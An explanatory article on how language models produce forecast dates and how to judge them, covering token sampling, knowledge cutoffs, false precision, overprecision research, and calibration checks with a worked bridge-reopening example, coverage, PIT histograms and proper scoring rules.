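# Calibration and false precision in dates predicted by language models

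## What a language model does when it names a date

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a law will pass or a road will reopen. The models often answer with a particular month or day, even when the evidence fits dates spread over several years. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It shows false precision if it answers in a finer unit, or with a narrower range, than its knowledge supports. A model can be good at forecasting in general and still show false precision. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions.

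### From a question to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, a model usually has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

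*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a probability of 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%. The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature makes "cat" come up nearly every time, and a high one makes the three words more equally likely. The software can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token, so that, in principle, the same text always gets the same continuation.

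Models generate dates in the same way. After "The bridge should reopen in", a model assigns some probability to the name of each month, and also to "early", "late" and "about". If the software draws "July", every later token depends on that choice. The reader sees only one of the many sentences the model could have produced.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, only if known. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Each answer was an exact date, with nothing to suggest that another attempt would give a different one. They ran the test in May 2025 and asked about a past fact, but the software draws tokens the same way when the question is about the future.

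A token's probability measures how likely that text is to come next, which is not necessarily the model's forecast for the event. If "July" has a probability of 30%, the model's forecast that the bridge will reopen in July could be higher or lower. The same month could also appear as "07/2027", or be covered by "mid-2027" or "the summer", and each wording has its own probability. A wording can also be probable just because people often write it.

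### What the answer draws on

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability.

Developers call the date when the collection of text stops the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, about ten months earlier, as Barolo notes. The gap can now be shorter. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and its training data ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's product page. OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

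After pretraining, a model mainly continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of requests paired with good responses. Then people compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable. For models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, developers also reward correct results in mathematics and programming. All of these steps change the model's next-token probabilities, and so affect whether its reply to a question about a bridge starts with a month, a range or a statement that nobody can tell yet.

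A language model has no clock. In Anthropic's apps, a hidden block of text called the system prompt supplies the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for one model, gives a knowledge cutoff of the end of May 2026. It instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date, and to point to web search for anything newer.

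That line of text can have unintended effects. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, on questions whose answers do not depend on the date, and changed only the date in the system prompt, using the dates of 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by up to 14 on school mathematics. Those figures compare the extremes of a whole year of runs, so the difference between two ordinary days is smaller. No date was reliably better than another. The tests included no forecasts, but they suggest that two people who ask about the same bridge a day apart could get different months just because the date in the prompt changed.

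Web search can supply information about events after the cutoff. The model produces a search request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. OpenAI lists search as a tool that GPT-6 Astra supports, so developers can leave it out of their products. Even with search results in the text, the software still draws the answer token by token.

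### A bridge closed for repair

In an invented example, a city closes a bridge for repair on 1 January 2027, and someone asks a model when it will reopen. The training data described above ends before that day. Without search, the model has only the wording of the question and what its training text contained about bridges and repairs in general.

Suppose the best available evidence supports a lognormal distribution of waiting times for the bridge, with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.8. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The wait is therefore as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. Each has a probability of about 19%, the first for more than 24 months and the second for less than 6. This shape suits repairs, which cannot finish before they start but can overrun by years. A log standard deviation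 of 0.8 puts about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 2.2 of the median, or roughly 5 to 27 months.

This spread is a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities that a forecaster gives to all possible outcomes. A point forecast is a single predicted date or number, such as "July 2027". Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts of an uncertain future should be distributions, but grants that decisions, reporting rules and habit often require a single value.

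Between the whole distribution and the single date lie quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. For a date, the 90% quantile is the day by which the event has a 90% chance of having happened. For the bridge that day falls in October 2029, about 33 months after the closure. Any quantile of this distribution follows from one formula:

waiting time in months = 12 × exp(0.8 × z)

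Here z is the matching point on the standard bell curve, which is 0 for the 50% quantile, 1.28 for the 90% and 1.645 for the 95%.

A prediction interval, also called a window when it covers dates, is the range between two quantiles. Its nominal level is the forecaster's stated probability that the range contains the outcome. The usual 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, leaving a 5% chance of a miss on each side. With z at −1.645 and 1.645, the formula gives about 3 and 45 months, so the window for the bridge runs from April 2027 to September 2030.

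That interval is very wide, and a forecaster can give a narrower one by lowering the nominal level. The 50% interval runs from the start of August 2027 to September 2028, but it has a 50% chance of missing the actual date, and it excludes July 2027, the most likely single month.

### Three dates for one bridge

A 50% interval can leave out the most likely month because the distribution is lopsided. In a lopsided distribution, the usual ways of picking a "central" value give different results. The mode is the most likely value, and the median splits the probability in half. The mean is the average waiting time over many bridges like this one, and a few very long closures pull it upwards.

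| Value | Months after closure | Date | Chance that the bridge is open by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 3.2 | April 2027 | 5% |
| Mode | 6.3 | July 2027 | 21% |
| Median | 12 | January 2028 | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | May 2028 | 66% |
| 95% quantile | 44.7 | September 2030 | 95% |

"July 2027", "January 2028" and "May 2028" are all defensible point forecasts from the same knowledge, though the first and last are ten months apart. The most useful one depends on how errors are penalized. Someone who wins a bet only by naming the right month should pick the mode. The median minimizes the average penalty when the penalty is proportional to the size of the miss, and the mean minimizes it when the penalty grows with the square of the miss. A bus company that pays for detours by the month and faces many such closures should budget for the mean.

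Some institutions publish the mean, median and mode of their forecasts. The Bank of England's Inflation Report did so in 2019, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021). Most people who ask for a prediction don't specify which one they want. As a result, according to the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, whom Gneiting quotes, some forecasters report their mean, others their median or mode, and others another quantile, while users may assume that they all report the mean.

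His simulation shows how badly this can mislead. One forecaster knew the process that generated a volatile asset price and always predicted its true mean, while another predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the second had a slightly smaller average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error and this price had a median far below its mean. The informed forecaster did much better on squared error, which is minimized in expectation by predicting the mean. The question "When will the bridge reopen?" also doesn't specify which kind of value to give, so if the reply is just "July 2027", the reader can't tell whether it is a mean, a median or something else.

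The most likely date may also have a low probability. July 2027 runs from six to seven months after the closure. The chance that the bridge has reopened is about 19% by the end of June and about 25% by the end of July, which leaves roughly 6% for July itself. No other month is more likely for the first reopening, yet the answer "July 2027" will be wrong about 94 times in 100. For "summer 2027", meaning June to August, the chance is about 17%, because it rises from 14% at the end of May to 31% at the end of August. The summer answer is therefore about three times as likely to be right as the July answer, even though they sound like looser and tighter wordings of the same forecast. Both are probably too early.

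If a model does reply "July 2027", it could mean that July is the most likely month, that the bridge has an even chance of being open by then, or that the city has announced a date. Someone planning a commute or a delivery route around the bridge needs to know which is meant long before anyone can check the answer. Checking whether such claims are accurate is a separate matter, and it takes many forecasts and outcomes. A reopening in 2029 would be unlucky for the forecaster, but the distribution above allows for it, so this bridge alone can't settle the question.

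## When an exact date claims more than is known

A forecaster who says the bridge will reopen in July 2027, when the evidence supports about a 6% chance of that, will probably be wrong. Even if the bridge does reopen that month, the forecaster had no good reason to pick July over the months around it.

The July answer shows false precision whether or not it comes true, because its grain is too fine for the evidence. The grain is the unit of time the answer uses, such as a day, month, year or decade. Dowden describes nearly the same idea in *Being Pseudoprecise*, part of his logic textbook on LibreTexts. He calls a claim pseudoprecise if it has "a higher degree of precision than circumstances warrant". Mark Twain joked that the Mississippi was 1,000,003 years old, because a geologist had told him three years earlier that it was a million. Dowden points out that the river could be exactly that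 old, but Twain had no grounds for the 3. Other claims are pseudoprecise because no exact value exists. Unlike a bridge reopening, working from home did not become normal on a particular day.

A range given with a probability is too narrow if the chance that the date falls inside it is lower than that probability. For example, "May to October 2027" is too narrow as a 90% window for the bridge, because the chance that the date falls in that period is only about a third.

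A more precise date needs more evidence. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), a test of how well models recall the dates of past events, scores the year, month and day separately and multiplies the three accuracies to get the full-date accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy on years, 50% on months and 20% on days would therefore get 8% of full dates right.

A forecast can miss without being falsely precise. The 90% window for the bridge, April 2027 to September 2030, has a one-in-ten chance of missing, and if it does, the forecaster may have done nothing wrong. Forecasters can also avoid false precision without being vague. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) imagines a pundit who warns that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". Nobody can check that without knowing what counts as a crisis and when "soon" ends. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, addressed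 this problem by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. The bridge window is very wide, but it isn't vague, because its start and end dates are clear.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three things, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student overestimates his score if he thinks he got five answers right but got only three. He overplaces himself if he thinks he came top but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's answer is right. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, at most about ten should be wrong, so their judgments are overprecise if 20 of them scored above five.

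Moore and Healy formally define overprecision as having a probability distribution that is narrower than it should be. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for 90% ranges around numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the truth less than half the time. Questions with only two possible answers, such as "Will the bridge be open by the end of 2027?", are less useful for this test, because being too sure of the chosen answer is both overestimation and overprecision.

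Single-number estimates can also reveal overprecision. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured how far people shift an estimate when errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other. Someone who is unsure should shift a long way to avoid the worse error. Participants shifted too little, given how much they actually knew.

Overprecision is a fault in the forecaster's beliefs, while false precision is a fault in the answer. Someone with exactly the right distribution for the bridge can still reply "July 2027", and someone wrongly certain of July can hide that certainty by replying "in the next few years". Asking for a range will fix the problem if only the answer is too precise, but if the distribution behind the answer is too narrow, the range will be too narrow as well.

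### Why people prefer answers that are too narrow

A prediction of "some time between 2027 and 2060" for the bridge is almost certain to be right, but it is no use to a commuter. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their tests, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), people who knew that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 compared two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety percent preferred "140–150", even though only the wider range included the true number.

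Their model explains this with two penalties. The penalty for inaccuracy is the distance from the truth to the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range. The penalty for being uninformative grows with the width. If the logarithm of the width stands in for that second penalty, as an illustration, then:

total penalty = |truth − midpoint| ÷ width + w × ln(width)

The weight w is how much the listener cares about informativeness. "140–150" scores 1.4 + 2.3w and "50–300" scores 0.06 + 5.5w, where a lower score is better. The narrow range therefore scores better for any listener whose w is above about 0.4.

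People who produce estimates also seem to give up some accuracy for precision. In a 1997 study, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose how precise to make each answer. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, they could mark a century, a decade or an exact year, among other options. Their answers contained the truth 55% of the time. Another 43 students had to give ranges that they were 95% sure of. Those ranges were not significantly wider, and only 43% of them contained the truth. The median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

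Wider ranges did go with larger errors, and someone who named a decade was usually off by no more than two decades. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such a range as a hint about the likely size of the error, not as almost certain to contain the truth.

The conflict is worst for people who know little. A person with moderate knowledge can find a level of precision that is both safe and useful. According to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), people who know less have no such level available, and participants in that position often gave an informative answer that they had little confidence in. They could avoid this when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

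The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a narrow guess isn't necessarily overconfident. A guess has to be narrow enough to be useful, so someone who knows how unsure they are may still sensibly give up some accuracy for a narrower answer. That seems right for casual guesses, but a forecaster who attaches "90%" to a range of dates has already set how accurate it must be, and can't then give up accuracy to make the range narrower.

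### Why "14 March" sounds exact

A bare date comes with no probability, so readers have to infer how exact it is. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains that people make such inferences by assuming that a speaker is cooperating, and therefore gives as much information as the conversation needs but doesn't say things "for which you lack adequate evidence". In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The person asking obviously needs a town, and so concludes that the speaker doesn't know which one.

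A reader who gets "14 March" can presume that the model has some evidence about the day, because a cooperative speaker without any would have said "in the spring". Grice adds that a speaker who quietly breaks one of his rules of conversation is liable to mislead. He was writing about people, but the model doesn't need to have intentions for a reader to make this inference. The reader only has to treat its reply as they would a person's.

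People tend to understand round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. In *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, Krifka describes a sign near Zurich airport that warns drivers of a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it ridiculous, but "100 metres" would seem normal to them. He argues that someone who means "roughly 38" could use the shorter word "forty", so a listener who hears "thirty-eight" can rule out the approximate meaning. "Forty" could be exact or approximate, but the approximate meaning is more likely because it covers more possible values.

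Which dates and durations count as round depends on the calendar and the clock. Krifka notes that "The house was built in twelve months" sounds approximate, while "eleven months" sounds exact. On his account, "2030" can stand for the years around it because it is a natural mark on a scale of decades. "14 March" is a mark only on a scale of days, so it sounds exact to the day.

Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, dispute part of this. They asked 420 American English speakers whether a sentence such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" was a reasonable description when the bowl held 33. People were more forgiving of round numbers than of numbers like 32. But when other participants judged what a speaker had meant, they overwhelmingly took both kinds as exact. On this view, "about" is what makes "about 2030" approximate, and "2030"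 alone means that year. A date like "14 March" is exact on either view. The experiments used counts of objects, so people may interpret years differently. A forecaster who means roughly 2030 should write "about 2030" anyway, since it adds only one word.

### Hard cases

A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and Egypt on 2 August 2027. Astronomers know enough to give the exact day, and could even give the minute. Good forecasting methods narrow their ranges when the outcome is nearly certain. For example, the solar-power forecast intervals in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) shrink to almost nothing at night. But the forecaster itself must have the knowledge. A model that retained no reliable record of the eclipse and produced a plausible day would show false precision, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday,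 even though other people know the date.

Whether a legal deadline justifies an exact date depends on the question. Suppose a law requires the city to publish a report on the bridge by 30 June 2027. That date is the correct answer to when the report is due. Saying that the report will come out that day is a forecast, because officials may finish early or late and legislators may move the deadline.

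A company's announced launch date is similar, except that the announcement is also evidence. There might be a 60% chance of a launch on the announced day, 14 March, with most of the remaining 40% spread over the following months. Naming the day is reasonable when giving the most likely outcome, but "It will launch on 14 March" leaves out a large chance of delay. "The company has announced 14 March, and launches like this often slip" is better, if the forecaster has evidence for the second part.

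A precise median from rough inputs is harder to judge. Say a model estimates a median wait of 12.3 months for the bridge and converts it to 10 January 2028. Dowden defends an average of 2.3 children per family because it describes a calculation and doesn't imply that any family has 2.3 children. By the same reasoning, "my calculation gives a median of 10 January 2028" can be accurate. But if 11 or 14 months would have been just as reasonable, the median could be anywhere from December 2027 to March 2028. Someone who presents 10 January as the day by which the bridge has an even chance of being open is claiming too much. It makes sense to keep the extra digits while calculating, to avoid rounding errors, and to drop them from the answer.

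An exact date can also be right by luck. If a model picks 14 July 2027 for the bridge, its chance of being right is roughly one in 500. Among thousands of people asking similar questions, a few will get the correct day, and they may well be the ones who tell their friends, even though their answers had no better support than the others.

### Does an exact date mislead?

The case against exact dates is a short argument:

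1. A specific date implies specific knowledge.
2. The model lacks that knowledge.
3. So the answer misleads.

If a user writes "Give me one date and nothing else", an exact date implies very little about how much the model knows, because the request ruled out anything looser. But most people just ask when a bridge will reopen, which leaves the model free to answer with a year or a range. Even a single date can come with a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding a clause. "There is a station around the corner" implies that the station is open, unless the speaker adds "but I don't know whether it is open". Models can add such warnings without prompting. In an example from *QuantSightBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 forecast Montréal's population in 2027 as about 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52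 to 4.96 million. It attached no probability to the range, but a reader could see roughly how uncertain the forecast was.

Planners need a single date to book a crew, but a date to plan around isn't the same thing as a prediction, because the right one depends on the planner's costs. If each month that the planned date is too early costs nine times as much as each month that it is too late, the best date for the bridge is the 90% quantile, October 2029, instead of the median, January 2028. A model can't choose between them without information about those costs, so the planner needs the distribution, or at least a few quantiles.

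The claim that the model lacks specific knowledge is false when the model has found an official announcement. A median date can also be an honest summary of what the model knows, if the answer identifies it as a median, as in "There's an even chance that it will be open by January 2028." But a median doesn't show the spread. Two repairs can have the same median date even if the 90% window is six weeks for one and more than three years for the other.

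Most readers probably know that forecasts are uncertain, but an exact date can still mislead them about how uncertain a particular forecast is. Often their only clue is whether the date is given to the day, the month or the year. Harford's article has an example with a probability instead of a date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "not unreasonable", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". His listeners learned that the 10% was rough, but not whether 1% or 50% would have been reasonable too. Similarly, someone given "14 March" and a general warning that forecasts can be wrong doesn't know whether to allow for a week's delay or two years'.

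So the argument applies to a bare date given in reply to an open question, when the model has no special information about that date. It fails when the model has a good source, and it is much weaker when the answer also gives the spread of likely dates.

### Signs that the grain is too fine

Users can often spot false precision before the event, most easily by asking the question again in a new conversation. Some variation is normal, since identical prompts can produce different outputs even with fixed settings (*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, 2026). Rewording the question is a stronger test. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) took 104 forecasting questions, used GPT-4 to write three paraphrases of each, and measured the largest gap between the probabilities that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave to different versions. The same method works for dates. If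 ten attempts at the bridge question give months from May 2027 to February 2029, the month in any one answer carries very little information. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a low temperature can produce the same unsupported month every time.

Another sign is that the date doesn't change when relevant facts do. If a user adds that the contractor has gone bankrupt, or that inspectors have found cracks in the foundations, and the answer is still July 2027, the date probably never depended on much information about the repair. Ranges can also fail to change when they should. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, for ranges at confidence levels from 60% to 95%. Ranges should widen as the confidence level rises, but they found no correlation between confidence level and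 range width.

Windows should also widen for more distant events. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (2021) analysed weather forecasts whose average 90% interval, for both wind speed and temperature, was about 40% wider at 48 hours ahead than at 12 over the three weeks used to fit the model. In the ten days that followed, however, the intervals for 36 hours ahead were slightly wider than those for 48. Still, if a language model gives three-month windows for both the reopening of the bridge and the opening of its replacement in the late 2030s, at least one is probably too narrow. The comparison only works for similar kinds of event, because an election with a fixed date in 2032 can be easier to date than a repair due to finish next year.

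## How calibration is checked against what happened

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose an unsupported date before the event. Checking whether the model's stated probabilities are right requires collecting many of its forecasts, waiting for the outcomes and comparing the two.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that turned out to contain the true value. If a model gives 90% intervals for the reopening dates of 200 bridges and 150 reopen inside their intervals, its coverage is 75%. A calibrated model's coverage should be about 90% here, so this model's intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

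A forecaster can get good coverage without making good predictions. *QuantSightBench* points out that a range from minus infinity to infinity always contains the truth. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by giving "2027 to 3000" for nine bridges and a date in the past for the tenth. Errors can also cancel out in the average. If a model's 90% windows contain the dates of every road repair but only 80% of court rulings, it has 90% coverage on an even mix of the two.

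Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, so a tester can measure it before the outcomes are known. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, since a forecast of "3 p.m. on 14 July 2027" is extremely sharp even if it turns out to be wrong.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show why a tester needs to check both the coverage and the width of a forecaster's intervals. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number standing for the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster knew the state and gave the correct bell curve. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, like someone who predicts every July day from July averages. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome almost equally often, 90.0% of the time for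 the informed forecaster and 90.7% for the other, but the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the other's 4.65. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible, meaning with the narrowest intervals, subject to calibration.

A model that answers "3 to 45 months" for every closed bridge may have perfect coverage, but an engineer who has read the inspection reports can give a narrower window for each bridge and be right just as often.

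### A check on the whole distribution

A 90% window tests only two quantiles. To test the rest of the distribution, statisticians use the probability integral transform (PIT). An event's PIT value is the probability the forecaster gave to it happening by the date it actually happened. Under the distribution used here, the PIT value is 0.22 if the bridge reopens in the middle of July 2027 and 0.81 if it reopens on 1 January 2029.

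A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them should be roughly flat. A tenth of all events should come before the forecaster's 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. Forecast distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A sloped histogram indicates bias. For dates, a concentration of values near 1 means that events tend to happen later than the forecaster expected.

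Suppose a model has the right median for many bridges like the example but uses a log standard deviation of 0.4 when the correct value is 0.8. Its 90% windows run from about 6 to 23 months and contain the actual outcome only 59% of the time. About 41% of the PIT values then fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for a calibrated model.

Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate for the histogram. With 20 bars, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% intervals. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, advises care over the number of bars when the test set is small. Twenty forecasts in 20 bars would average one per bar, and the shape would be mostly noise. If a model gives only its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, a tester can instead count the outcomes in the six ranges they define. These should hold 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and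 5% of the outcomes.

Forecasts can be poor even when their histogram is flat. The simulation included a forecaster who gave each task at random to one of three students. One student's predictions were half a unit too high, another's were half a unit too low, and the third's were centred correctly but too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors balanced out and the histogram looked flat.

### Proper scoring rules

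A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number, computed from the forecast and the outcome. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, which matters when comparing published results.

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. The idea goes back to the Brier score, which a 1950 paper introduced as a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. It applies to yes-or-no questions:

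Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is b, the expected score is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest when p equals b. For "Will the bridge be open by the end of August 2027?", b is 31%. Stating 31% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 5% gives 0.28.

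Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believed 31% would expect a penalty of 0.43 for saying 31% and only 0.31 for saying 0%, so they would do better by feigning certainty. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, has a similar flaw, because it treats 51% and 99% the same.

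A good forecast can also get a better proper score than a weaker one even when its calibration looks worse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. But her Brier scores total about 0.85 over the 100 questions, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.99.

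For a single quantile, the usual score is the pinball loss. If q is the forecaster's quantile at level τ and x is the outcome, then:

pinball loss = τ × (x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q

The 90% quantile for the bridge's reopening is October 2029. The penalty is 9 if the bridge reopens ten months after that date and 1 if it reopens ten months before. The 90% quantile was the best date for the planner who had to book a crew, because a late reopening would also cost the planner nine times as much as one that was early by the same amount.

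The interval score, also called the Winkler score, applies to a window from l to u. At the 90% level it is:

interval score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance by which the outcome misses the window)

The factor is 2 divided by the chance of a miss at the nominal level. That chance is 0.1 here, so the factor is 20. The score also equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses of l and u, with l treated as the 5% quantile and u as the 95% quantile.

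Take two windows for the bridge, both presented as 90% windows. "June to August 2027" runs from 5 to 8 months after the closure, so its width adds only 3 to the score. The trouble is the penalty for late openings. With the bridge's distribution of waiting times, the expected number of months beyond the end of the window is:

16.53 × Φ(0.8 − k) − u × Φ(−k), where k = ln(u ÷ 12) ÷ 0.8

Φ is the share of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point, and 16.53 months is the mean wait. For u = 8 this gives 16.53 × 0.904 − 8 × 0.694, or 9.39 months. Multiplying by the factor of 20 gives 187.9. A similar calculation gives the penalty for early openings.

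| Window | Width | Expected penalty, early | Expected penalty, late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2027 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 187.9 | 195.0 |
| 3.2 to 44.7 months (April 2027 to September 2030) | 41.5 | 0.8 | 21.1 | 63.4 |

Lower scores are better, and the honest window's expected score is less than a third of the summer window's. On any single bridge, though, the summer window has about a 41% chance of scoring better, because its score is lower whenever the bridge reopens before roughly the end of October 2027. If the bridge reopens in July, the summer window scores 3 and the honest window scores 41.5. If it reopens in January 2029, the summer window scores more than 300.

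When scores are in months, the longest projects can dominate the average. To address the same problem with quantities of very different sizes, *QuantSightBench* took the logarithm of the outcome and of both ends of the range before scoring. A tester can do this for dates by first converting them to waiting times from a fixed start. On this scale, the two bridge windows have expected scores of about 12.8 and 3.3.

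The interval score can also identify the better forecaster when coverage and average width would mislead. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% intervals, using 100,000 simulated steps of a process whose volatility kept changing. All three methods covered about 95% of outcomes. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 units on average, scored 10.64 (with the sign reversed so that lower is better), while a method with an average width of 4.00 scored 9.55. The first method's intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain, and it kept its overall coverage near 95% only because its intervals were too wide at other times.

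For a whole distribution there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt

F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by time t, and the bracket is 1 if it had happened by then and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by t?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over every possible t. The CRPS has the same units as the waiting times. For a single date, it is the size of the error, so a tester can compare dates with distributions directly. For the bridge, the expected CRPS is 7.1 months for the full distribution, 9.5 for the median date and 11.0 for the middle of July 2027.

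In the long run, a forecaster does best on all of these scores by giving the true distribution, or the right quantiles of it. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that the scores can rank two flawed forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A tester should therefore choose the score to suit the use of the forecasts, preferably before seeing the results. Scores are also hard to compare across sets of questions, because some dates are harder to predict than others. For example, anyone with an almanac can get a nearly perfect score on eclipse dates, but no one can score that well on the dates of bridge repairs.

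### How many outcomes a verdict needs

One missed date is weak evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster whose 90% windows contain the actual date only 80% of the time misses twice as often as a calibrated one, so a single miss only doubles the odds that a forecaster is this overconfident rather than well calibrated.

With 20 independent windows, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. A calibrated forecaster should average 18 hits. It has about a 32% chance of getting 17 or fewer, so 17 hits is no reason to suspect that the windows are too narrow. Its chance of getting 13 or fewer is about 0.2%, so 13 hits is strong evidence that they are.

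Passing such a test is less informative. A forecaster with a true coverage of 60% would get 13 or fewer hits about 75% of the time, but one with 80% coverage would do so only about 9% of the time. Detecting the milder miscalibration takes more outcomes. With 100 windows, a calibrated forecaster has about a 4% chance of getting 84 or fewer hits, while one with 80% coverage has about an 87% chance.

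If a forecaster's 90% windows are calibrated, the standard error of their measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n), where n is the number of windows. That is 6.7 percentage points for 20 windows and 3 for 100, and it would be about 1 point for the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench.

These figures all assume that the outcomes are independent, and dates often aren't. A steel shortage delays many bridges at once, and twenty forecasts of when AI models will pass various exams all depend on the same rate of progress. If there is a 10% chance of a national strike that would push every bridge past its window, and otherwise all of them reopen inside it, each window has a 90% chance of being right. But the tester will see either 20 hits or none. For milder dependence, a common approximation to the effective number of independent outcomes is:

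n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between one miss and another. With 20 windows and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is only about 3. Asking a model about the same bridge a hundred times adds no outcomes at all.

When many questions depend on the same event, the wrong forecaster can also come out on top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American politics in 2025, which a model has to answer as if it were still 2023 and the presidential election were a coin toss. A model that assumes one candidate will win has an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set. A model that averages over both results can't score that high. When many models compete, the winner is therefore likely to be one that was overconfident and happened to guess right. They suggest testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so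 that a single election affects only one of them.

The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. In a dataset that Paleka and others built in 2024, an automatic search resolved 1% to 5% of the questions incorrectly. If 5% of the recorded dates were wrong and those dates all fell outside the predicted windows, a true coverage of 90% would be measured as 85.5%.

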